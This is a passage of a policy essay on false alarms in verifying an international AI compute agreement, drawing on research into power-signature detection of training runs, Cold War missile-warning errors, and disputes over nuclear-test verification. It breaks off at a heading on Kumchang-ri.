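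Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power use of a single H200 chip with an external probe. Across 930 five-second recordings, the method distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The 3% error rate includes both missed training and other work mistaken for training, so it is not a false-positive rate.

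A power meter outside a whole building would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated data to test whether training could be detected this way. They set their detector to flag 1% of five-minute periods in which no large training run was under way. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so if each flagged period counted as a separate alarm, a data center with no large training run would trigger about three false alarms a day.

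Combining the evidence over a whole day works much better. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test raised 3 false alarms, a rate of 0.15%. If inspectors started a new test every day at each of 1,000 data centers, they would get one or two false alarms a day. Given the statistical uncertainty in the simulation, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one every two days to four a day.

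False alarms could be a bigger problem at real data centers than in the simulation. Kimpson and colleagues warn that they might be correlated, for example because some background pattern persists for weeks. The same building would then raise an alarm day after day, and officials might mistake the repeated error for confirmation. The detector looks for the regular rise and fall in power that training produces about once a second, and other work can have a similar rhythm. Testing a finished model on a large batch of questions might trigger it. A small training run that the agreement allows might also trigger it, because the detector doesn't measure whether a run exceeds the limit.

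Adding the built-in chip readings might not resolve such a case. They include power use, so a permitted job with an unusual power pattern could trigger false alarms in both systems.

### A million checks a day

Cankaya expects an agreement to screen millions of workloads every day. At that scale, even a tiny error rate produces frequent false alarms. If inspectors make a million checks a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, they will get one false alarm a day on average, and at least one on 63% of days.

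| False-positive rate for each check | False alarms from a million checks a day |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 a day |
| 0.01% | 100 a day |
| One in a million | 1 a day |
| One in a billion | 1 every 2.7 years |

Published results are not precise enough to show which row would apply. Rinberg and colleagues give the false-positive rate of their test as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the introduction. If the rate applied to every check, the difference would be 9,900 alarms a day. Karvonen and colleagues evaluate their method at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is reasonable for a company looking for bugs but far too high for an agreement under which each alarm counts as a possible violation.

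A rate of one in a million is also hard to prove. Inspectors would need about three million independent checks with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the true rate was that low. *Beyond atol and rtol* reports no false alarms in its 3,960 correct runs or in 30,000 runs of harmless variants, but notes that many of those runs shared the same inputs and that the totals do not establish a rate of one in a million. Once an agreement was in operation, inspectors could make three million checks in three days, but they could not be sure that every alarm in a trial period was false unless both sides agreed to test the equipment only on work whose contents they already knew.

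Most of these alarms would be easier to deal with than an alarm about a hidden building, because inspectors could run the same work again. An error caused by a stray particle flipping a bit in a chip's memory would be very unlikely to recur. If such errors occurred independently in one in a million checks, two in a row on the same piece of work would occur about once in a trillion. Rerunning the work would remove nearly all the random errors within hours. Systematic errors, such as those caused by unapproved software or a badly calibrated checking device, would recur every time and look much more like cheating, so they are the false alarms most likely to reach a president.

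### A real violation by someone else

An alarm can be correct about a prohibited training run and still lead to a false accusation. If inspectors entered the building in the inland province and found 10,000 H100s training a model above the limit, they would have proved that someone broke the rules, but not that the Chinese government ordered it.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers three possible violators: a secret government project, a generally law-abiding AI company, and rogue academics or other researchers with fewer resources. He thinks making the research illegal might cut total effort on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this estimate speculative. If he is roughly right, some prohibited research would continue, part of it without any government's approval.

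The size of a project is evidence about who is behind it. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that needed less computing power than 8 H100s provide. A university group could afford that, but few groups outside governments and large companies could assemble 10,000 chips in secret.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that private groups carry out nine out of ten prohibited runs, and that 80% of government projects but only 5% of private ones use more than 10,000 chips. A large prohibited run would then have a 64% chance of being a government project, and a smaller one a 2% chance. If the president had only the two independent alarms from the earlier example, the 67% chance that the building was a covert site would mean a 43% chance that it was a covert government project.

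Renting chips makes it harder to identify who broke the limit. Cloud customers can use chips remotely, so the owner of a data center, the company training a model there and the host government could all be different parties. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show who uses it, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The dispute over Moonshot involved chips that the company had allegedly used outside China. If a Chinese company broke the limit in a third country, Washington would have to decide whether to accuse the company, the host country or Beijing.

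A government can also breach an agreement without ordering a prohibited run. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require each party to prohibit and prevent certain AI research, so a government that failed to notice a rogue project might be at fault. The obvious remedy for this failure of policing would be for the government to close the site and arrest the people responsible. An accuser might suspect that the arrests were staged to protect a state project. To find out, investigators would need contracts, payment records and interviews with the staff, and an attack on the building could destroy much of this evidence.

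## What Cold War missile-warning errors show about escalation

During the Cold War, American and Soviet officers repeatedly received false warnings of nuclear attack. Each government thought the other might strike first, and its leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. No false alarm led to a nuclear launch. This is the best historical evidence that rivals can survive false alarms. Whether it applies to a suspected data center depends on why the officers held back. Their restraint depended on what the signal looked like, what they already believed, how much time they had, what they could check the signal against, and what they did in the meantime.

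### How many alarms reached senior officials

NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command, ran the American warning system. Satellites detected the heat of missile engines, radars tracked objects in flight, and duty officers at four command posts discussed anything suspicious in conference calls. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), gives the number of calls at each level over 18 months.

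| Type of conference | Who took part | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials and the president | 0 | 0 |

The officers held about seven conferences a day, with about one threat assessment for every thousand conferences. Hart and Goldwater say it was a continuing problem to avoid missing a launch without overwhelming the officers with irrelevant detections. Striking this balance would also be a continuing problem under a compute agreement.

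Frequent false alarms probably made the officers calmer, since nearly every alarm they had ever handled was false. The risk was that they would dismiss a real one. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). (The Archive is a research institute that publishes declassified documents.)

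None of the four threat assessments involved an attack. On October 3, 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile from a submarine off Oregon. William Odom, the military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, got the Pentagon's call at 4 a.m. He told Brzezinski that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The alarm of March 15, 1980, came from real missiles that a Soviet crew had launched for training. One missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*.

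Errors in NORAD's own computers caused the other two. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, lists a fifth threat assessment on June 6, 1980. But officers contained that alarm at a lower level, according to a White House memorandum from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

### The simulated attack of November 1979

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack because software that simulated one for a test had got into the live warning display. The signal was therefore realistic, with 1,400 missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive.

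According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, some people were skeptical of the warning from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. The officers could also check the display against the satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no launches. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the checks to President Jimmy Carter in a memorandum that accompanies *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed inconsistencies within a minute. The threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

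But the Archive reports that eight minutes after the first display, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and Brown had an interest in defending the system, so his six-minute figure may be inaccurate.

Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert.

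The best-known story about this alarm may combine it with the false alarm of June 3, 1980. Robert Gates, later the head of the CIA, wrote that Brzezinski was woken at three in the morning and told of 250 missiles, then 2,200. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he heard that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates blamed an exercise tape, which fits November 1979, but the hour and the numbers fit the June 1980 alarm at least as well.

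The Soviet government had done nothing to cause the mistake, but the two governments quarreled over it. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", wording that Shulman thought gratuitously insulting. The Soviet government answered that the reply was unsatisfactory.

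### The chip failures of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to show that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the early hours of June 3, 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) gives Defense Secretary Harold Brown's timed account to President Carter of a false alarm. Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles from submarines, and seconds later 200. Within two minutes, bomber crews were running to their aircraft to start the engines. Six minutes after the first display, the same screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles from submarines, then 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed.

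Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan five months earlier, and a submarine's missiles could arrive within minutes. Even so, Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no launches, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. Bomber crews started their engines anyway because Strategic Air Command required this on any indication of attack, so that the bombers could escape a real one.

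The Pentagon's duty officer tried to end the incident by convening a threat assessment conference, so that everyone would know there was no threat. But such a conference automatically started preparations for war, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening. A formal consultation under a compute agreement could backfire in the same way if it was also the signal for each side to start dispersing its chips.

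Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false missile warnings reappeared, and Strategic Air Command's crews started their engines again. A program NORAD had installed to catch the error missed it. Brown told Carter that the incidents weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". He also worried that repeated false alarms would cause people to ignore a real warning.

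NORAD changed the format of the test message so that it no longer included a missile count. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. This rule required almost no resources, but the command adopted it only after reacting to two false alarms in a week.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war, but the GAO thought the false alarms had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both could be right if the danger was in how Moscow might react to American precautions. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with one of their own, a defense official could only hope that the Soviets had equally good safeguards.

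### Petrov's five missiles and the Norwegian rocket

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite sent a warning that the United States had launched a missile. Four more warnings followed. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that the satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The sun, the satellite and an American missile field in Montana were almost exactly in line, so the clouds could have reflected sunlight toward the satellite.

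Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of checking the warning, had reasons to believe it and to doubt it. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks before, and relations with Washington were very bad. But Petrov expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and the satellite system had entered service only that year. The satellites were supposed to give Soviet leaders about 30 minutes of warning, compared with 15 from ground radars. Petrov reported a false alarm before the radars could have confirmed or ruled out an attack. The radars later showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today.

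Petrov probably did not save the world by himself. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Peace Magazine, 2000) reported that the alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. In *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), Podvig said that nobody would have launched anything on the basis of that information, and that Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on their own soil. A declassified CIA study contradicts his second point, because it attributes a launch-on-warning doctrine to the Soviet Union. Even under that doctrine, several levels of command above Petrov would also have had to accept the satellite warning as real.

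Petrov's reasoning would be of little use to the analyst studying the building in the inland province. He could dismiss a warning of five missiles because it did not look like the attack he expected, but a single modest building with no declared purpose is what she would expect a covert training site to look like. Petrov's superiors also gave other officers little reason to copy him. He believed that the investigators tried to make him a scapegoat to avoid admitting that the satellites had flaws.

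The false alarm of January 25, 1995, came after the Cold War, when relations between Russia and the United States were much better. Scientists had launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radar, it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Stanislav Petrov had reasoned during the 1983 false alarm that a real attack would involve many missiles. That argument was weaker in 1995, because a single missile exploding at high altitude could blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

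The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, the radars showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Some specialists doubt that the alert was as serious as Yeltsin made it sound. A compute agreement would rely heavily on declarations, and a declaration that stayed in the wrong ministry would help as little as Norway's notice of the launch did.

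### RYAN and Able Archer

The alarms described so far began with a machine and ended within about half an hour. The Soviet program RYAN, whose name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", was a years-long search for signs of an American surprise attack. It is the closest Cold War parallel to a spiral of suspicion over covert AI training.

Much of what is known about RYAN in 1983 comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He later published some of the instructions he had received. Moscow wanted its officers to watch for signs such as lights burning late in government buildings and unusual blood drives. According to Gordievsky, officers reported these signs even when they did not think war was coming, because headquarters had asked for them. The reports then made headquarters more worried, and it asked for more.

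Such a search can turn ordinary events into alarming reports. Suppose headquarters lists 300 signs of war preparations, and each appears in 5% of peaceful months but 20% of months before an attack (these figures are invented). In peacetime, officers will find about 15 signs a month. An analyst who saw the complete results would be reassured, because the month before an attack should produce about 60. But if officers report only the signs they find, headquarters will accumulate about 180 warnings a year without learning that about 285 signs were absent each month.

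An American agency could make the same mistake if it told its staff to look for covert Chinese data centers and recorded every suspicious cooling tower, but did not record which sites turned out to be chemical plants.

In November 1983, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which its headquarters rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. That year's exercise used new message formats and simulated moving forces from normal readiness to general alert. According to Gordievsky, Moscow feared it might be cover for a real attack.

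Some Soviet forces did react. Leonard Perroots, an American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, wrote in 1989 that the Soviet 4th Air Army had gone on an alert that "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The National Security Archive (2025) republished his memorandum after the State Department had removed it from an official history. Perroots had advised against raising the readiness of American forces in response, and he later asked what might have happened if they had taken that precaution. Two CIA officials accepted that another officer might have recommended doing so, with "serious escalatory consequences".

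The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent body that advised the White House, investigated after Perroots complained. Its 1990 report, based on more than 75 interviews, concluded that Washington might have inadvertently put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". The board had little doubt that the Soviets were genuinely worried, and thought at least some of their forces were preparing to preempt or counter a NATO strike. It also criticized American intelligence for assuming that Soviet leaders must know the United States would not start a war, which is the error at the center of Jervis's spiral model.

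In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles rejects the idea of a near war in 1983. He argues that RYAN was still a research and development project that year and could not have sounded an alarm. He traces most of the evidence for a near miss to four versions of Gordievsky's recollections. Soviet officials who would have been involved do not mention Able Archer in their memoirs, and historians who have used archives from the Soviet side tend to be the most skeptical. Miles also quotes Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983, telling an ally in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

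Miles argues persuasively that there is no good evidence of Soviet leaders considering a first strike. American officials' belief that Moscow was frightened does not prove that it was, and even the 1990 report described the depth of Soviet concern as hard to gauge. But the evidence for the 4th Air Army's alert came from American signals intelligence, so it does not depend on Gordievsky, and Perroots's memorandum became public only after Miles's article. Other Soviet documents suggest that senior figures feared a strike under cover of the exercises "to varying degrees", in the words of the National Security Archive. Important Soviet archives are still closed, so the absence of a document proves less than it would in Washington.

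Most likely, some Soviet commanders took precautions against an attack that their leaders did not really expect. The escalation stopped there because an American general did not respond. This supports part of the spiral model, since a routine exercise on one side produced a nuclear alert on the other, but the later steps in the model did not follow.

### How close the close calls were

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued from such cases that complex organizations will have accidents nobody foresees, and that safeguards can cause accidents of their own. The false alarm of June 1980 fits his argument well, since it was caused by a message meant to test the lines, and an aircraft took off because of the conference called to end it. Sagan also thought that officials were reluctant to learn from mistakes and preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless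 technician. He warned that if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, the Americans might have launched their bombers or done something worse.

Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, replied to such fears in a 2017 article, "On the Brink—Really?" He reviewed dozens of supposed close calls since 1945 and concluded that they were less close than people believed. He argued that human prudence and effective safeguards are enough to explain the absence of nuclear war, with luck playing little part.

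The absence of an accidental war cannot settle the dispute, because even if the chance of one had been nearly 10% a year, the world would have had a 5% chance of getting through thirty years without one. The details of the cases are more informative, and they mostly support Tertrais. In 1979 and 1980, the officers checked the sensors and distrusted the display, and nobody convened the conference that would have included the president. In 1983, Petrov's warning still had to pass through several levels. Sagan's best point is that most of the false alarms came at fairly quiet times, though Petrov's did not.

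However, Tertrais's argument concerns nuclear war, and governments can use force on a much smaller scale. On September 1, 1983, for example, the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner, which had strayed into its airspace, after officials mistook it for a spy plane. All 269 people on board died. Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, later said they would not have shot it down if they had known what it was. The plane was about to leave Soviet airspace, and shooting down one aircraft must have seemed far less dangerous than launching a missile.

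A suspected data center would be more like the airliner than a missile warning. It would be a single target that a government could attack without intending a general war. If the government also thought the site was about to finish training a dangerous model, it would feel similar pressure to act before the chance was gone. Destroying the airliner did not lead to a war either, which suggests that a false alarm could end in a limited attack more easily than in an uncontrolled one.

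### Minutes and months

People soon learn whether a missile alarm was false. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to cross between the two countries, and if nothing has exploded by then, there was no attack. There is no such deadline for settling suspicions about the building in the inland province. If the analyst finds no evidence of training this month, the chips could be idle, or they could be training a model in a way she can't detect.

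The analyst's checks are also weaker than a missile-warning officer's. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the officer thinks there is a 10% chance that a mass attack is under way, and the satellites and radars would miss such an attack only once in a thousand times. If they detect nothing, the chance falls to about 0.01%. Now suppose the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the building is covert, and her next check would miss half of all covert sites. If that check finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 5%. Her check misses more because a cheater would design a covert site to escape notice, whereas missile crews could not hide the launch of hundreds of missiles.

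More time does have advantages. The president could ask Beijing about the building, send inspectors, or wait for a defector, none of which was possible in the few minutes a missile alarm allowed. Officials would also be less likely to act out of panic or because a checklist required it, and they would have time to notice when several reports came from the same mistake.

But a suspicion that lasts for years gives a government many more occasions to act on it. If an unresolved suspicion had a 1% chance of provoking an attack each month, the chance over five years would be 45%. At 0.1% a month, it would be about 6%. The monthly chance might well fall as officials got used to the suspicion, or rise when a new government came to power or the two countries clashed over something else. Missile alarms were most dangerous during a crisis, and a suspicion that lasts for years is more likely than a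 brief alarm to overlap with one.

Waiting was also safer in the missile cases. American leaders could disbelieve an alarm because their missile submarines would survive an attack and could retaliate afterward. A government that feared a rival's decisive lead in AI might think it had no such second chance, although its nuclear arsenal would still give the rival a strong reason for restraint.

States can also keep looking for signs of a feared attack after it fails to come. Able Archer ended on November 11, 1983, without an attack, but the Soviet Union and its allies went on developing RYAN for years.

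## Disputes over nuclear tests and suspected nuclear sites

Arguments over whether a rival is breaking an arms agreement have lasted months or years, much longer than missile alarms. Disputes over nuclear tests are the closest precedent for a compute agreement, because they involved a numerical limit and measurements made from thousands of kilometers away. Of the five American accusations in this section, three were wrong or very probably wrong, one was right, and one is unresolved. These cases don't show how often such accusations are wrong, because people remember the disputes that caused trouble and forget the suspicions that officials quietly dropped.

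### A limit of 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, banned underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 13 kilotons.) The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, but both governments said they would observe the limit in the meantime.

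The Americans had to estimate Soviet yields from a distance. An underground explosion shakes the ground as an earthquake does, and seismometers more than 2,000 kilometers away can record the waves. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains the method. Analysts measured the height of the waves at many stations, corrected for distance, and averaged the results to get a magnitude, which is a logarithmic measure of size. They then found the yield Y, in kilotons, from a formula of the form

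M = A + B log Y + bias correction,

where M is the magnitude, and A and B are constants fitted to explosions whose yields were already known. Those explosions were American and French, and the analysts calibrated the formula for the test site in Nevada.

The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, is cold and solid and transmits them well. An explosion there would therefore look larger than an identical one in Nevada. The effect is greatest for P waves, the compression waves that analysts relied on most, because they travel down through the hot zone, while surface waves mostly avoid it. By comparing the two kinds of wave, seismologists found that P-wave magnitudes from the two sites differed by 0.3 to 0.4.

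A small difference in magnitude makes a large difference in yield. The government kept its own constants secret, but the Office of Technology Assessment printed a Nevada formula for another type of wave, in which magnitude rises by about 0.76 for each tenfold increase in yield near 150 kilotons. If P waves followed the same slope, a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons that registered 0.35 too high would appear to have a yield of

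150 × 10^(0.35 / 0.76) ≈ 430 kilotons.

The bias correction was supposed to remove this error, but a correction that was too small removed only part of it.

| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton Soviet test |
|---|---|
| None | 430 kilotons |
| 0.1 | 320 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 240 kilotons |
| 0.3 | 170 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 150 kilotons |

Panels of seismologists repeatedly told the government to subtract more, and it did so several times. The seismologists Richards and Kim (1997) recall that research pointed to the bias in the 1970s and that changing the official procedure took more than ten years of wrangling.

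### How the bias became a "likely violation"

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests "constitute a likely violation" of the treaty. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, one of two arguments behind the suspicion was that several Soviet tests had registered much higher magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons. The difference in geology would produce this gap even between tests of equal size.

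The other argument was that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan had become markedly bigger about two years after the signing. If the Soviets had been testing at the limit before then, they must have been exceeding it since. Skeptics replied that testing there had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and that the Soviets might have moved their larger tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya, their Arctic site.

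Ordinary measurement error would also have made some legal tests look illegal. If estimates are accurate to within a factor of two, 95% of those for a 150-kiloton explosion will fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and half will be above the 150-kiloton limit. Some methods of estimation put about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests over the limit, but the same methods put about as many American tests over it.

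Whether the Soviet Union appeared to have broken the limit depended largely on the correction used. Using a correction of 0.35, the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues calculated that the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 averaged 153 kilotons. With a correction of 0.2 and the slope used above, the same six would average about 240 kilotons. Studies of the whole series by Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, concluded that the Soviets were observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons. The studies could not rule out that a single test had slightly exceeded the limit, but the negotiators had allowed for accidental breaches because a device's yield is hard to predict exactly.

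More measurements would not have corrected the bias, because every Soviet test registered too high for the same reason. Analysts could make a similar mistake about compute if they estimated the size of Chinese training runs from electricity use, with a formula based on Nvidia chips. If the Chinese chips needed twice as much electricity per operation, every run would look twice as large as it was, and a run at 60% of the limit would look like a clear violation.

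Doubts about measuring Soviet yields also delayed the exchange of data that might have eased them. They were part of the reason the Senate declined to approve the treaty, and only ratification would have brought into force a protocol requiring each side to hand over geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions for each distinct testing area. Many experts doubted that these data would have settled much, since the protocol gave neither side a way to check the yields it received.

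### The joint measurements of 1988

The obvious way to find the bias was to measure a Soviet explosion at close range and compare the result with the seismic estimate. The Americans had a technique for this called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the working part shortens gives the yield to within a factor of about 1.3.

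The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX at every test above 50 kilotons, which would have put American staff at the Soviet site each time. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a few calibration explosions would be enough. Once seismologists knew the correction for the site, their distant instruments would be about as accurate as CORRTEX, and the visits could stop.

By May 1988 the two governments had agreed to measure each other's explosions by both methods, and they carried out the experiments that August and September, one at each test site. An uncertainty of a factor of 1.3 in the CORRTEX yield corresponds to about 0.09 in magnitude, and the typical scatter in P-wave estimates adds about 0.12. If the two errors are independent, a rough calculation shows that one explosion would determine the bias to within about 0.15. That is enough to distinguish a bias of 0.35 from no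 bias, but not from a bias of 0.25.

Moscow's consent to calibration was also evidence that it had not been cheating. As the Office of Technology Assessment notes, a calibration applies to past explosions as well as future ones, so a government that had been cheating for a decade would have been helping its accuser prove it. A state accused of exceeding a compute limit could similarly offer to do a training run of known size on its own chips while its rival's instruments record it.

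The argument over the treaty ended in 1990, when the two governments agreed on a new protocol that allowed measurements at the test sites. The treaty came into force that December. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) drew on more than two years of research into the monitoring. A better estimate helped end the dispute, as did access to the test sites and a much friendlier relationship between the governments. The mistaken suspicion had helped keep the treaty unratified for years, but it had not led to anything like an attack.

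### An earthquake near a busy test site

By 1997 Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, although neither Russia nor the United States had ratified it. That August, American satellites photographed workers at Novaya Zemlya lowering equipment into the ground and running cables to nearby buildings. Smith (1997) reported in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* that one analyst called the activity "a dead ringer" for preparations for past tests.

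On August 16, at about five in the morning local time, seismometers recorded a tremor of magnitude 3.5 in the area. The timing made analysts more suspicious, because the Soviets had usually held their tests on the hour. An earthquake also seemed an unlikely coincidence. Ringdal (1997), writing for a Norwegian seismic observatory, identified only one earlier confirmed earthquake near Novaya Zemlya, in 1986.

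Within about an hour, computers at an international data center in Virginia had placed the tremor at sea, more than 60 miles from the island, which should have ended the matter. But two days later, a committee of about ten specialists met under the CIA's chairmanship and discarded the readings from Russia and Sweden because those sensors were not properly calibrated. Without those readings, the committee still thought the tremor was probably at sea, but could not rule out the test site.

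The committee's alert was then garbled before it reached senior officials. The version they received placed the event at the test site without qualification, and gave the coordinates of an old nuclear test instead of the most likely position at sea. Two days later the National Security Council called a meeting. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador, and the senior American diplomat in Moscow made a similar complaint. Russia denied the charge and demanded an apology, according to RFE/RL.

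Scientists outside the American government settled the question quickly. Norwegian scientists told the Pentagon on August 21 that they were quite confident the event was offshore. Richards and Kim presented the rest of the evidence in *Nature*. The water there was about 400 meters deep, and nobody had seen the huge drilling operation that a test under the seabed would need. The first two kinds of seismic wave arrived eight seconds too far apart to have come from the test site. Their relative strengths were typical of an earthquake, and a small aftershock followed four hours later. The nearest station in the treaty's monitoring network was out of service that day, so the comparison of wave strengths relied on a Finnish station outside the network.

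The U.S. government was much slower. The committee began to back down after two weeks, and on November 4 a panel of experts concluded that the tremor was "almost certainly" not nuclear. But CIA (1997), the agency's statement of the panel's findings, added that experts could not say for certain whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. Eugene Herrin, one of the panel's four members, had told a reporter two weeks earlier that it was an earthquake. Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime* criticized the panel's evasion for giving a misleading impression of how well the monitoring network could perform.

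Officials and scientists whom Smith interviewed attributed some of the delay to distrust of Russia and some to reluctance to admit a mistake. The Pentagon also withdrew permission for the data center's director to present the center's findings at a scientific meeting. Russia said its activity on the island consisted of weapons experiments without nuclear fission. The United States had conducted similar experiments in Nevada that summer and rejected a proposal to let international observers watch them.

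The alarm therefore had two unrelated causes, a secretive but apparently permitted experiment and an earthquake. An official who noticed a secretive construction project in China in the same month that a shipment of chips went missing could likewise connect the two. In 1997 the tremor's location showed that the experiment had not caused it, but there might be no equally decisive evidence that the missing chips had gone elsewhere.

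### The accusation against China

A dispute over a much weaker tremor is still open. On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear explosive test on June 22, 2020. He added that China was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons, according to Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026). China denied the charge. It has signed the test ban but not ratified it, and its last official underground test was in 1996, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

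Eleven days later another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, released some of the evidence. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that a station in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, which Yeaw traced to Lop Nur, the Chinese test site about 450 miles away. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion".

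The body that monitors the test ban was far less certain. CTBTO (2026) confirmed the same day that its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level. Nobody could determine the cause with confidence from these data alone.

Outside analysts have not settled whether the test took place. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found nothing in satellite images to prove or disprove the accusation. A search of several geological databases found no event at the site that day. The seismologist Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, considers three possibilities: an explosion too small for the network to detect, an event that routine processing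 missed, and no event at all. Newer methods of comparing waveforms can recover some events that analysts missed in 2020, so reexamining the old recordings may reveal more.

Any estimate of an explosion's size depends on an assumption about concealment. For the Russian test site, Richards and Kim estimated that a magnitude of 3 would correspond to about 50 tons of TNT if the bomb were in firm contact with the rock, but to a few thousand tons if it went off in a very large cavity that muffled it. A magnitude of 2.75 would mean somewhat less in both cases. An accuser who assumes muffling can therefore treat a faint signal as a sign of a carefully hidden test, so the faintness no longer counts in China's favor. An American official could likewise explain a weak power signal from the building in the inland province by assuming that the operator had disguised it.

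The United States is trying to improve the evidence. In the fall of 2026 it set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn what a muffled nuclear test would look like, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026). But as in the 1980s, analysts will have to correct for the difference in rock before applying the results to Lop Nur.

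The treaty provides for on-site inspections and other procedures to handle disputes like this one, but they cannot be used until it comes into force. That requires nine more ratifications, including those of China and the United States. For now there is no way to settle the accusation. It has had little visible effect on relations between Trump and Xi, who held their summit in Beijing three months later.

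### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

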